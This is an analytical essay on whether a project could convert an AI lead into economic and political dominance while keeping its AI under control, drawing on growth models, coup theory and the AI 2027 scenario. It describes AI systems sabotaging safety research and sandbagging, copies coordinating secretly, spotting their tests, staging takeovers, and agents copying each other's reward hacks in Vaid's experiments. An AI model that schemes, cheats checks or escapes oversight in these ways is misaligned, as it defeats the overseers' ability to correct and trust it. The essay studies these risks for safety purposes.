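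Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 21% of them the economies converged. In 28% the model's conditions favoured a growing lead, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. In the remaining 51% the leader became at least 100 times richer. If a leader that rich spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its hardware spending would be at least ten times the follower's total income.

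| What drives the lead | How it works | Share of hundredfold leads |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving technology | Better AI speeds up work on the next AI | 96% |
| Reinvestment in hardware | Income buys chips, which run more AI and give developers more experience | 4% |
| Use alone | Use gives developers experience, and the improved AI attracts more use | 2 simulations out of 2,024 |

These figures depend heavily on the ranges, so they aren't forecasts. In five-eighths of the range for the first mechanism, technology improves itself, so about 2,500 of the simulations should have started from that assumption. About 78% of those produced a hundredfold lead, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. On this model, a project that only spreads its AI widely is unlikely to gain a hundredfold lead within 20 years. To do so, it would also need AI that speeds up AI research, and so would face the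 problems of controlling research agents.

A follower can also fight back. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then restricted the leader's access to hardware and slowed its progress. Medium-strength measures prevented a hundredfold lead in 68% of cases without self-improving technology, but in only 6% with it.

Sytsma assumes that AI stays under its operators' control, so the model doesn't test whether dominance and control are compatible. But Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, which is hard to reconcile with close control. If control required people to do 5% of all work, an economy could produce at most about 20 times what the same people could produce without AI. To be 100 times richer than an equally populous country without AI, it would have to leave people no more than 1% of the work. Sytsma finds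 that a lasting lead is still possible if AI replaces people imperfectly, though it would probably develop differently.

Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to political or military dominance. The failure of American pressure on North Korea suggests that it might not.

### Selling AI without giving it away

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers a more extreme outcome, in which one country produces nearly all the world's output. It starts from the idea that AI could make growth speed up as an economy gets larger, because output could buy more AI workers, who would produce more output. Suppose two economies that don't trade start at 60 and 40 and follow the same accelerating path. By the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, to 600, the smaller will have reached only 100. When the larger reaches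 6,000, the smaller will still be below 120.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country had the same AI, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. To achieve economic dominance, a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output at the start. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share by leading in AI, and notes that the country and its allies together already produce more than half.

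The more serious obstacle is that rivals can copy the leader's technology, and selling AI abroad helps them do so. Forethought gives the example of American AI instructing workers in German factories. The American company would be paid, but the new robots would be in Germany, and the next generation would probably be built there too. A government could forbid such sales, but it would lose revenue, and companies in other countries might take the customers.

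A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects secrets to become much easier to keep once AI does the research. No human employee would know anything worth leaking, and no human spy could join a research team made up entirely of AI. This is plausible, but it would be a dangerous way to protect a lead, because people can't check what the AI is doing with the technology if none of them know how it works.

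A company could coordinate its sales more easily than a country, but Forethought thinks it would probably fail to outgrow the world because it would start with so few factories and machines. If it started with $1 trillion worth and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. If it doubled once a year, it would need almost nine years. Doubling every month would leave people very little time to approve what the AI was building, and by the end the AI would be running more of the world's industry than everyone else combined.

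### What electricity did for armies

Ordinary economies adopt new technology much more slowly. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) studies electricity as an example of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and needs changes in other technologies before it yields its benefits. It argues that such a technology strengthens a country through many small improvements in its armed forces and through more productive industry, and that most of the benefit comes decades after the invention.

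Electricity transformed war through searchlights, radios, gun controls and factories, rather than the deadly rays people imagined in the 1890s. American industry didn't adopt electric power on a large scale until the 1920s, about 40 years after the dynamo and the light bulb. The US Navy took about 15 years to make full use of radio, partly because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority aboard ship.

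Early success with one application wasn't enough. Russia had such advanced electric mines that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877, and in 1904 Russia pioneered the jamming of enemy radio. But it had few trained electricians and depended on imported parts. When it fought Germany at Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could intercept Russian orders, and they captured 100,000 men.

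Russia's general poverty might explain this failure, so Ding and Dafoe compared it with Russia's record on submarines, which need a much narrower set of skills. Russia stayed closer to Britain in submarines. The comparison helps, though it covers only one pair of countries and one pair of technologies.

The history supports the premise that an AI lead gives a country power only if the country uses AI widely. Ding and Dafoe argue that countries without the necessary engineers and industry may never catch up, although other scholars had predicted that general-purpose technologies would spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. A rival with plenty of engineers and industry could do very well with slightly worse AI. A project with the best AI but few people able to apply it could end up like Russia with its mines.

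However, an electric motor doesn't choose what to do, and Ding and Dafoe mention autonomy as one way AI may differ from electricity.

### Millions of copies with narrow permissions

A project might get a large economic lead without building anything like a superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher raise the research question of whether AI able to replace ordinary human workers could be enough, and whether its developer could turn the lead into stable control. Sytsma's results make a hundredfold lead seem unlikely without self-improving technology, but a government might be satisfied with being three times richer than its rivals.

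Each AI worker could also have very narrow permissions. One copy might pay bills of up to $500 for a dental practice, while another planned routes for a bakery's vans. The copies would need the dentist's or baker's approval for anything unusual, so the project wouldn't have to find millions of reviewers itself. One copy could do about as much harm as a dishonest clerk, whereas an agent with all the copies' permissions could stop a city's food deliveries.

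The arrangement would also limit the project's power, because its customers would decide what the copies did. To use this economy against a rival, the project would need a way to command all the copies at once, for example to stop shipping goods to that rival. An AI that took control of that system could give its own orders to every copy.

Copies of the same model may also act alike without orders. Suppose each of 1,000 human clerks has a 1% chance of being disloyal. If the chances are independent, about ten will be disloyal, and it's practically impossible that half the clerks will be. With 1,000 copies of one model, there might be a 99% chance that all are loyal and a 1% chance that none are. Disloyal clerks also have to find one another and risk approaching someone who reports them, whereas copies with the same hidden aim would already agree. Each copy might wait for the same public event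 before acting.

A project could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and preventing copies from communicating with one another. But companies want AI workers to share information, just as they want human workers to. The growing lead in Sytsma's model also depends on using experience from deployment to improve the next AI. The project can collect this experience without letting copies communicate, but if it then trains a single new model on it and deploys that model everywhere, the copies will again be alike.

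### How cheating spread among agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents behave differently when they can see one another's work. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round, and most ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade bypassing the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

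Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a file of programs their teammates had submitted, labeled to show which had been accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file went on to cheat.

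Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the programs of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

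A project that had tested these agents one at a time would have badly misjudged how they behave together. The argument for narrow permissions depends on each copy's misbehaviour staying small and separate. If copies in thousands of companies could read the same record, one successful trick in an expenses department might soon become common, even if no copy planned it or exceeded its permissions.

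Seizing power would require much more than copying a cheat on a test. An agent that cheated got a passing program whether or not the others cheated. In a takeover, most copies would gain nothing unless many others acted at the right time, and they would have to hide their preparations from people. Vaid's agents copied a trick from an open file, and some may simply have learned from it how to pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are therefore good evidence that copies influence one another but weak evidence that they would conspire.

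The results also give a project some idea of how to limit cheating. Some models resist the influence of seeing a cheat accepted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. Warnings from honest agents also worked well if they came early. In one experiment with an unlabeled file, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

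Starting a fresh copy for each job also reduced cheating. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on the next problem. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, 39% did, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. However, a company's fresh copies would also lack most of the old ones' useful experience.

### Losing control without a revolt

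People could lose control even if every copy of the AI stayed honest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments and economies have served people's interests partly because they needed people's help. A company has to pay its workers enough to keep them, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, these institutions will need people less and may gradually stop serving them.

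People would still have votes and some money, but Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in one part of society to weaken people's influence in others. Companies that earn more by replacing workers with AI can spend more on lobbying for rules that let them replace the rest. This can happen without any of the AI systems seeking power.

A port, for example, might let an AI plan the loading of its ships because the AI wastes less space, then stop training human planners, and finally rebuild the terminal with a layout that only the AI can manage. By then the port would have to close for months to replace the AI.

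The same thing could happen to a whole country. Suppose its output rises from 100 to 400 in ten years, while the amount its people could produce without AI falls from 100 to 60 as workers retire or lose their skills. Switching off the AI would have caused little trouble in the first year, but after ten years it would cut the country's output by 85% while its rivals kept theirs running.

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares this kind of dependence to dependence on the power grid. The comparison is also reassuring in one way, because a country can close one power station at a time and choose what replaces it. It might correct AI in the same way, by retraining or replacing the system at one port while the others keep working. That wouldn't be possible if every port relied on the same faulty model. People would also need to notice the fault and have enough influence to insist on a repair, and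 Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that influence.

If the project's leaders did lose it, their economy might still be far larger than any rival's, but they couldn't threaten to change the economy's course because they couldn't carry out the threat. They would be unable to use their advantage as they wished, even though the AI hadn't seized it.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time to keep control

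The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect all this to happen much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They think adoption will take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because it depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change. A hospital, for example, won't let an AI prescribe drugs just because it has passed an exam.

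Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of many people's jobs, through approvals, audits, access limits and automatic cut-offs. They also think that companies usually have commercial reasons to keep control, because customers and regulators punish those whose products fail badly.

The history of electricity and the caution of organisations like hospitals support the view that AI adoption will be slow. But factories needed new wiring and new buildings before they could make full use of electricity, whereas an office worker can start using AI on their existing computer. AI can also do some of the reorganising that used to delay adoption. Programming is a strong counterexample to slow adoption, because AI took over most of the coding at the leading AI companies within a few years. Code is unusually easy to test, though, so other work may not change as fast.

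Slow adoption doesn't prevent dependence, either. A port that phases out the training of human planners over 20 years will still end up with none. The extra time helps only if people use it, for instance by keeping some planners in practice and running the port without AI for a week each year. Those precautions cost money every year and seem unnecessary until something goes wrong.

Slow adoption is a problem for a project that wants to dominate its rivals. Even in Sytsma's simulations with self-improving technology, hundredfold leads took about ten years on average to develop, and a rival with good engineers could use any further delay to catch up. The project could try to speed up adoption at home by relaxing the rules on AI in banks, hospitals and power companies, but Narayanan and Kapoor count those rules among the main ways to keep people in control.

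## Giving autonomy to an AI believed to be loyal

A project that could fully trust its AI would have no reason to keep it under close control. The project could hand the AI its budget, factories and weapons, because an AI that wanted only what the project wanted would never use them against it. On this view, premise 2, that turning an AI lead into power requires autonomy, still holds, but premise 4, that the AI would use its autonomy against the project, does not.

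Rulers have made a similar bet for as long as they have had armies. They need a force that can defeat their enemies, and they hope its commanders won't turn on them.

### AI workforces loyal to a few people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order they think is wrong. If AI loyal to one person did their jobs, that person could in principle run a country without anyone else's consent.

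Such loyalty might be open or secret. A president could openly insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and developers in a hurry might never settle whether the robots should put his orders or the law first. A chief executive could tell his company's AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until AI loyal to him was running the armed forces.

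Giving the AI autonomy benefits the owner only if the AI wants what the owner wants, and still does after it becomes stronger than the owner. Training might instead produce an AI that behaves loyally only while disloyalty would fail. A spy might already have made it loyal to someone else. Or it might be loyal today but build a successor that isn't.

Davidson and colleagues think developers might not avoid these failures. In their view, people might attempt a coup using an AI that only pretends to share their aims, and the coup might succeed at first, before the AI took power for itself.

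Their argument about secret loyalties also gives the owner a reason to worry. If outside auditors can't tell that an AI secretly serves the chief executive, he may be unable to tell that it secretly serves only itself. He has better access than the auditors, since he can examine the training data and knows what he ordered. But if AI did all the work to keep employees from finding out, none of them can check it for him.

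### The guardianship dilemma

In what political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*, a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of irregular leadership changes in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. The usual conclusion is that a ruler with dangerous enemies needs a strong army and therefore runs a high risk of a coup.

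McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this leaves out what happens after the coup, when the general who takes over has to face the ruler's enemies. When Malian officers overthrew their president in March 2012, they still had a Tuareg rebellion to fight, and within two weeks they had lost the main cities of the north.

In their model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. The general's strength *S* is his competence multiplied by these resources. The ruler's own guard has a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1). Whoever is in charge of the army afterwards has to fight an outside enemy of strength *T*, and a surviving general wins with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). He values ruling at 1, his present position at *b*, and death or prison at 0. Attempting a coup costs him *c*. He stays loyal if:

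*b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*) ≥ *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*

McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.3. With those values, a general whose army is four times as strong as the guard would choose as follows.

| Enemy's strength | Chance of beating the enemy | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty |
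| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 | Coup |

The coup has the same 80% chance of success in every row. The general stays loyal when facing the strong enemy because he would probably not live long enough to enjoy ruling.

If the ruler knows how strong the enemy is, she can always prevent a coup by keeping the army small enough, though it may then be too small to defend her properly. For example, if the enemy has strength 1, she would like an army of strength 3 but can safely have only about 2.2. If the enemy has strength 4, she can safely have the army she wants.

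Coups happen in the model only if the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who wrongly believes the enemy is strong pays for a large army, and its general, who knows the enemy is weak, removes her. If she instead wrongly believes the enemy is weak, she is safe from her general but may lose the war.

The model relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that every general would like to rule if he could do so safely. It also assumes that whatever helps him fight the enemy helps him equally in a coup, though a submarine is clearly more useful against the enemy. Researchers have found that coups are rarer during wars, as the model predicts, but that could also be because soldiers at the front have fewer opportunities to stage one.

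An army can also betray its ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the ruler from a rebellion. The threat of an enemy keeps an army loyal only if the army can't reach an agreement with that enemy.

### Choosing a less capable servant

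A ruler who doubts a general's loyalty might prefer someone less talented. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A competent vizier, or chief minister, is better at judging the enemy's strength, so he knows when betrayal would benefit him. A less competent one is more likely to stay loyal and costs less, but he wastes resources on threats that don't matter. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin find that rulers with more to lose put even more weight on loyalty, which helps explain some of their disastrous decisions.

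McMahon and Slantchev disagree. They think a ruler should hire the best general available and give him fewer troops, because a bad general loses battles, and talent costs her nothing while troops are expensive.

A project could apply either idea to AI. It could give wide powers to an older, weaker AI that it understands well, and accept that a rival with a better one might win. Or it could use its best AI and give it very few resources. If strength is competence multiplied by resources, an AI a thousand times as competent as a general is equally dangerous with a thousandth of his resources. Following McMahon and Slantchev's advice would then mean something like close control, which the project had hoped loyalty would make unnecessary. A very capable AI might also earn or steal resources of its own, whereas the general in their model has only what the ruler gives him.

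### What changes when the army is an AI

The main reason to expect an AI to be more reliable than a general is that developers can try to make it loyal. Generals have their own ambitions, and in McMahon and Slantchev's model they decide whether to stay loyal based on the rewards and risks. An AI that valued serving its owner as highly as ruling would have a *b* of 1 and would never attempt a coup, however strong it became. Developers can also retrain and test an AI in ways that no ruler could use on a general.

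This loyalty would have to be very strong, because a decisive advantage removes the other reasons for obedience. Once the project has beaten its rivals, *T* is close to zero. If the AI is also far stronger than any human guard, its coup is almost certain to succeed, and the condition for loyalty becomes *b* + *c* ≥ 1. If *c*, what the AI would lose by attempting a coup, is 0.3, then *b*, the value it places on its present position, must be at least 0.7. If *c* is only 0.02, because nobody could punish the AI for trying, *b* must be at least 0.98.

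The AI would therefore have the least reason to obey just after victory. The project couldn't infer much about how the AI would behave then from years of good service during the contest, because a disloyal AI would also have wanted to beat the rivals first. Leaving the rivals some power to strike back would preserve some of the AI's reason to obey, but it might not preserve much, since the AI could negotiate with the rivals or with their AI.

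An AI that handles a project's intelligence work would also know more about the enemy than the project's leaders do, and in the model, this gap in knowledge causes coups. The AI could exaggerate the threat to get more weapons. Generals do this too, but a president can usually ask another service or an ally for a second opinion. If every agency relies on the same AI model, another agency will probably give the same answer.

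Officers who plot a coup also have to recruit colleagues who may report them. Copies of one AI with the same hidden aim wouldn't face that risk. Some rulers make plotting harder by keeping presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command, and coups against those rulers are less likely to succeed, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, which discusses research by the political scientist Erica De Bruin.

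Davidson and colleagues recommend a version of this for AI, in which governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. In the example above, though, with no outside enemy left, a general with an army of strength 4 stays loyal only if the guard has a strength of about 3.3. So a project would need a second AI nearly as powerful as the first, and a reason to think that the two wouldn't cooperate.

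Leaders who replace their soldiers with AI so that nobody can refuse an order also lose the people who could have defended them against the AI. An officer who might have disobeyed an illegal order might also have cut the power to a data centre when the president asked. Leaders therefore depend more on having judged the AI correctly as they rely less on human consent.

### Whether an AI would trust another AI

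An AI that wanted more power might have to decide whether to trust a stronger AI of its own. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses economic theory to study this choice, with the example of Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that might take over the world to get the materials.

In Gans's model, the strong can take everything from the weak without losing anything. An owner who switches on an AI has a control problem, and loses everything, if the AI wants something different from the owner, is stronger than the owner, and wants more than it could get by taking everything from those no stronger than the owner.

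Gans adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and it can gain power only by creating one that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI would like such a helper but never switches one on, because the helper would be stronger, would pursue power instead of paperclips, and would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's, leaving it with no paperclips. It creates research AIs, because they can't take anything from it, but it stays too weak to seize resources and has to trade for them.

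Gans acknowledges that the result depends on whether an AI could solve a problem that people can't. If the paperclip AI could make a helper that reliably handed over what it seized, or could make itself stronger while keeping its goal, it would no longer have a reason to hold back. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2023) similarly argues that improved AIs would threaten their originals just as AI cleverer than people threatens people. On self-modification, Salib replies that an AI's goals might drift as it changed, and that the new version wouldn't want to change back. This is a good reason for an AI to be careful about rewriting itself, but a weaker reason not to run more copies of itself on more chips, which would increase its power without changing its goals.

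Gans's conclusion also gives little reassurance to a project that wants to use its AI against rivals. The paperclip AI starts with no power and has to decide whether to create some, whereas a project that gives its AI an army has already made that decision for the AI.

Like the paperclip AI, the project wants to switch on an agent stronger than itself and hopes to receive what that agent seizes. If nobody can make a powerful agent loyal, the project should refuse to switch it on, for the same reason the paperclip AI does. If the project can make one loyal, a misaligned AI with better researchers could probably do so too, and Gans's reason for expecting AIs to restrain themselves no longer holds. So a project can't consistently assume both that its own AI is loyal and that a disloyal AI couldn't build a loyal successor.

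### Two endings of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project imagined how such trust might turn out in *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario with two endings. In both, an AI named Agent-4 does most of the research at OpenBrain, an American company. By autumn 2027, Agent-4 shows signs of sabotaging work on AI safety. It does better at some of this work when researchers add random noise to its internal workings, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to do badly. A Chinese rival is two months behind, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

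In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then solves the problem that stops Gans's paperclip AI. With 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, it designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. It first cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share. Researchers then question isolated copies about their past work, and the copies contradict one another because they can no longer coordinate their answers. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which is also misaligned and speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. But Safer-1 reasons in plain English, so people can see what it is planning. They use it to develop better training methods and then a series of stronger models.

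After that, people grant the AI much the same things in both endings.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to political leaders | Agent-5, from December 2027 | Safer-3, from February 2028 |
| Research on the next AI | Agent-5, which people can't follow | Safer-4, which people can't keep up with |
| New factories | AI directs the workers in special economic zones | AI directs the workers in special economic zones |
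| Armed forces | Agent-5 takes on military roles | AI helps to build and run a robot army |
| Who ends up with power | Misaligned AIs, which kill nearly everyone in 2030 | The committee, which may or may not give it up |

The slowdown ending is the best case for trusting a loyal AI. The United States comes to dominate the world through an AI that could have taken power for itself but doesn't, and this happens only because the AI's training worked. By April 2028 the researchers can no longer check this for themselves, since AI has written most of the tests and safety arguments. If Safer-4 were misaligned, they would find out too late. Officials in the race ending also have impressive safety arguments and an AI that seems to behave well, so both groups would find it hard to tell from that evidence which ending they were in.

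*AI 2027* is a story, not evidence that either outcome is likely. Safer-2 is loyal because it was written that way, and *AI 2027* describes its slowdown ending as a forecast that makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, not as a recommendation. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) departs from it on whether OpenBrain would simply shut Agent-4 down, and adds two American competitors only a month behind. The scenario is useful mainly because it makes the bet specific. Those who win the bet hand over nearly the same powers as those who lose it, and the important difference is what they did beforehand.

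The slowdown ending also includes a form of Paine's second kind of disloyalty. The Chinese AI secretly offers to abandon its government in return for a share of the resources in space, and Safer-4 accepts. China's leaders hadn't fully trusted their AI at first, but by then it had proved useful and given them a great deal of convincing evidence that it was trustworthy.

### Granting autonomy in steps that people can reverse

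A cautious project might give its AI a little autonomy at a time and take it back at the first sign of trouble. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the *AI 2027* team, argues for something like this on a much larger scale. In the plan, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and keep the process reversible. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team wants the most dangerous period of development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

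Increasing an AI's autonomy in small steps is a good way to expose one that is clumsy or impatient. OpenAI's agents overstepped their limits in 2026 while people could still correct them. But a patient AI is harder to catch. Suppose the ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's model has no outside enemy and raises her general's strength from 0.2 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. At every step he does better by staying loyal, so she sees six periods of obedience. At 1.4 he attempts a coup, with a 58% chance of success. A devoted general would also have obeyed in all six periods, so she could not have learned from them which kind she had.

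She would learn more by making him believe that a coup would succeed when it wouldn't. Developers can test an AI in the same way, by giving it fake opportunities to misbehave. The AI must find them convincing, which becomes harder as the stakes rise. Faking command of an army is much harder than faking an unlocked password file, which is easy. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 recognises its tests because they are shorter and simpler than its usual work.

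Some grants are also much easier to withdraw than others. A project can freeze an AI's bank account in minutes, but it can't make the AI's successors forget what they learned from it or recover secrets the AI has already sent abroad. Recruiting and training replacements for dismissed human soldiers would take years. A project could therefore keep many of its options open by granting money and computing power before it grants influence over the next model, and by keeping its soldiers even after it thinks it no longer needs them.

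People may become unwilling to withdraw an AI's autonomy while they still can. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people could probably still switch Agent-5 off in December 2027. But senior officials talk to it for hours a day and would feel helpless without it, and the few people who are suspicious have no proof. Nothing dramatic happens that month, but the scenario describes it as probably the last in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

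Autonomy would be easier to withdraw if it expired automatically, because people would have to decide to renew it rather than to revoke it. In emergencies, the Roman Republic appointed a dictator with sweeping powers for no more than six months, and for about three centuries dictators gave up the office. But in 82 BC Sulla became dictator with no time limit after his army had captured Rome, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar took the office for life. Each commanded soldiers who were more loyal to him than to the republic, so nobody in the city could have enforced the old limit.

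An expiry date on an AI's authority would likewise work only while people had enough force to enforce it. Suppose a rival's forces have a strength of 100 and the project's human-controlled forces have 60. If strengths add up, the project needs an AI stronger than 40 to win, and people can still defeat that AI as long as it is weaker than 60. With an AI of strength 50, the project could beat its rival and then take back the AI's weapons.

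If the rival had a strength of 100 and the project's human-controlled forces had only 40, the project would need an AI stronger than 60 to win, and people couldn't defeat that AI. By this simple measure, people can win with the AI's help and still disarm it only if their own forces are more than half as strong as the rival's. They would also have to prevent the AI from interfering with those forces, because an AI that ran the army's communications could make them much weaker when people tried to use them.
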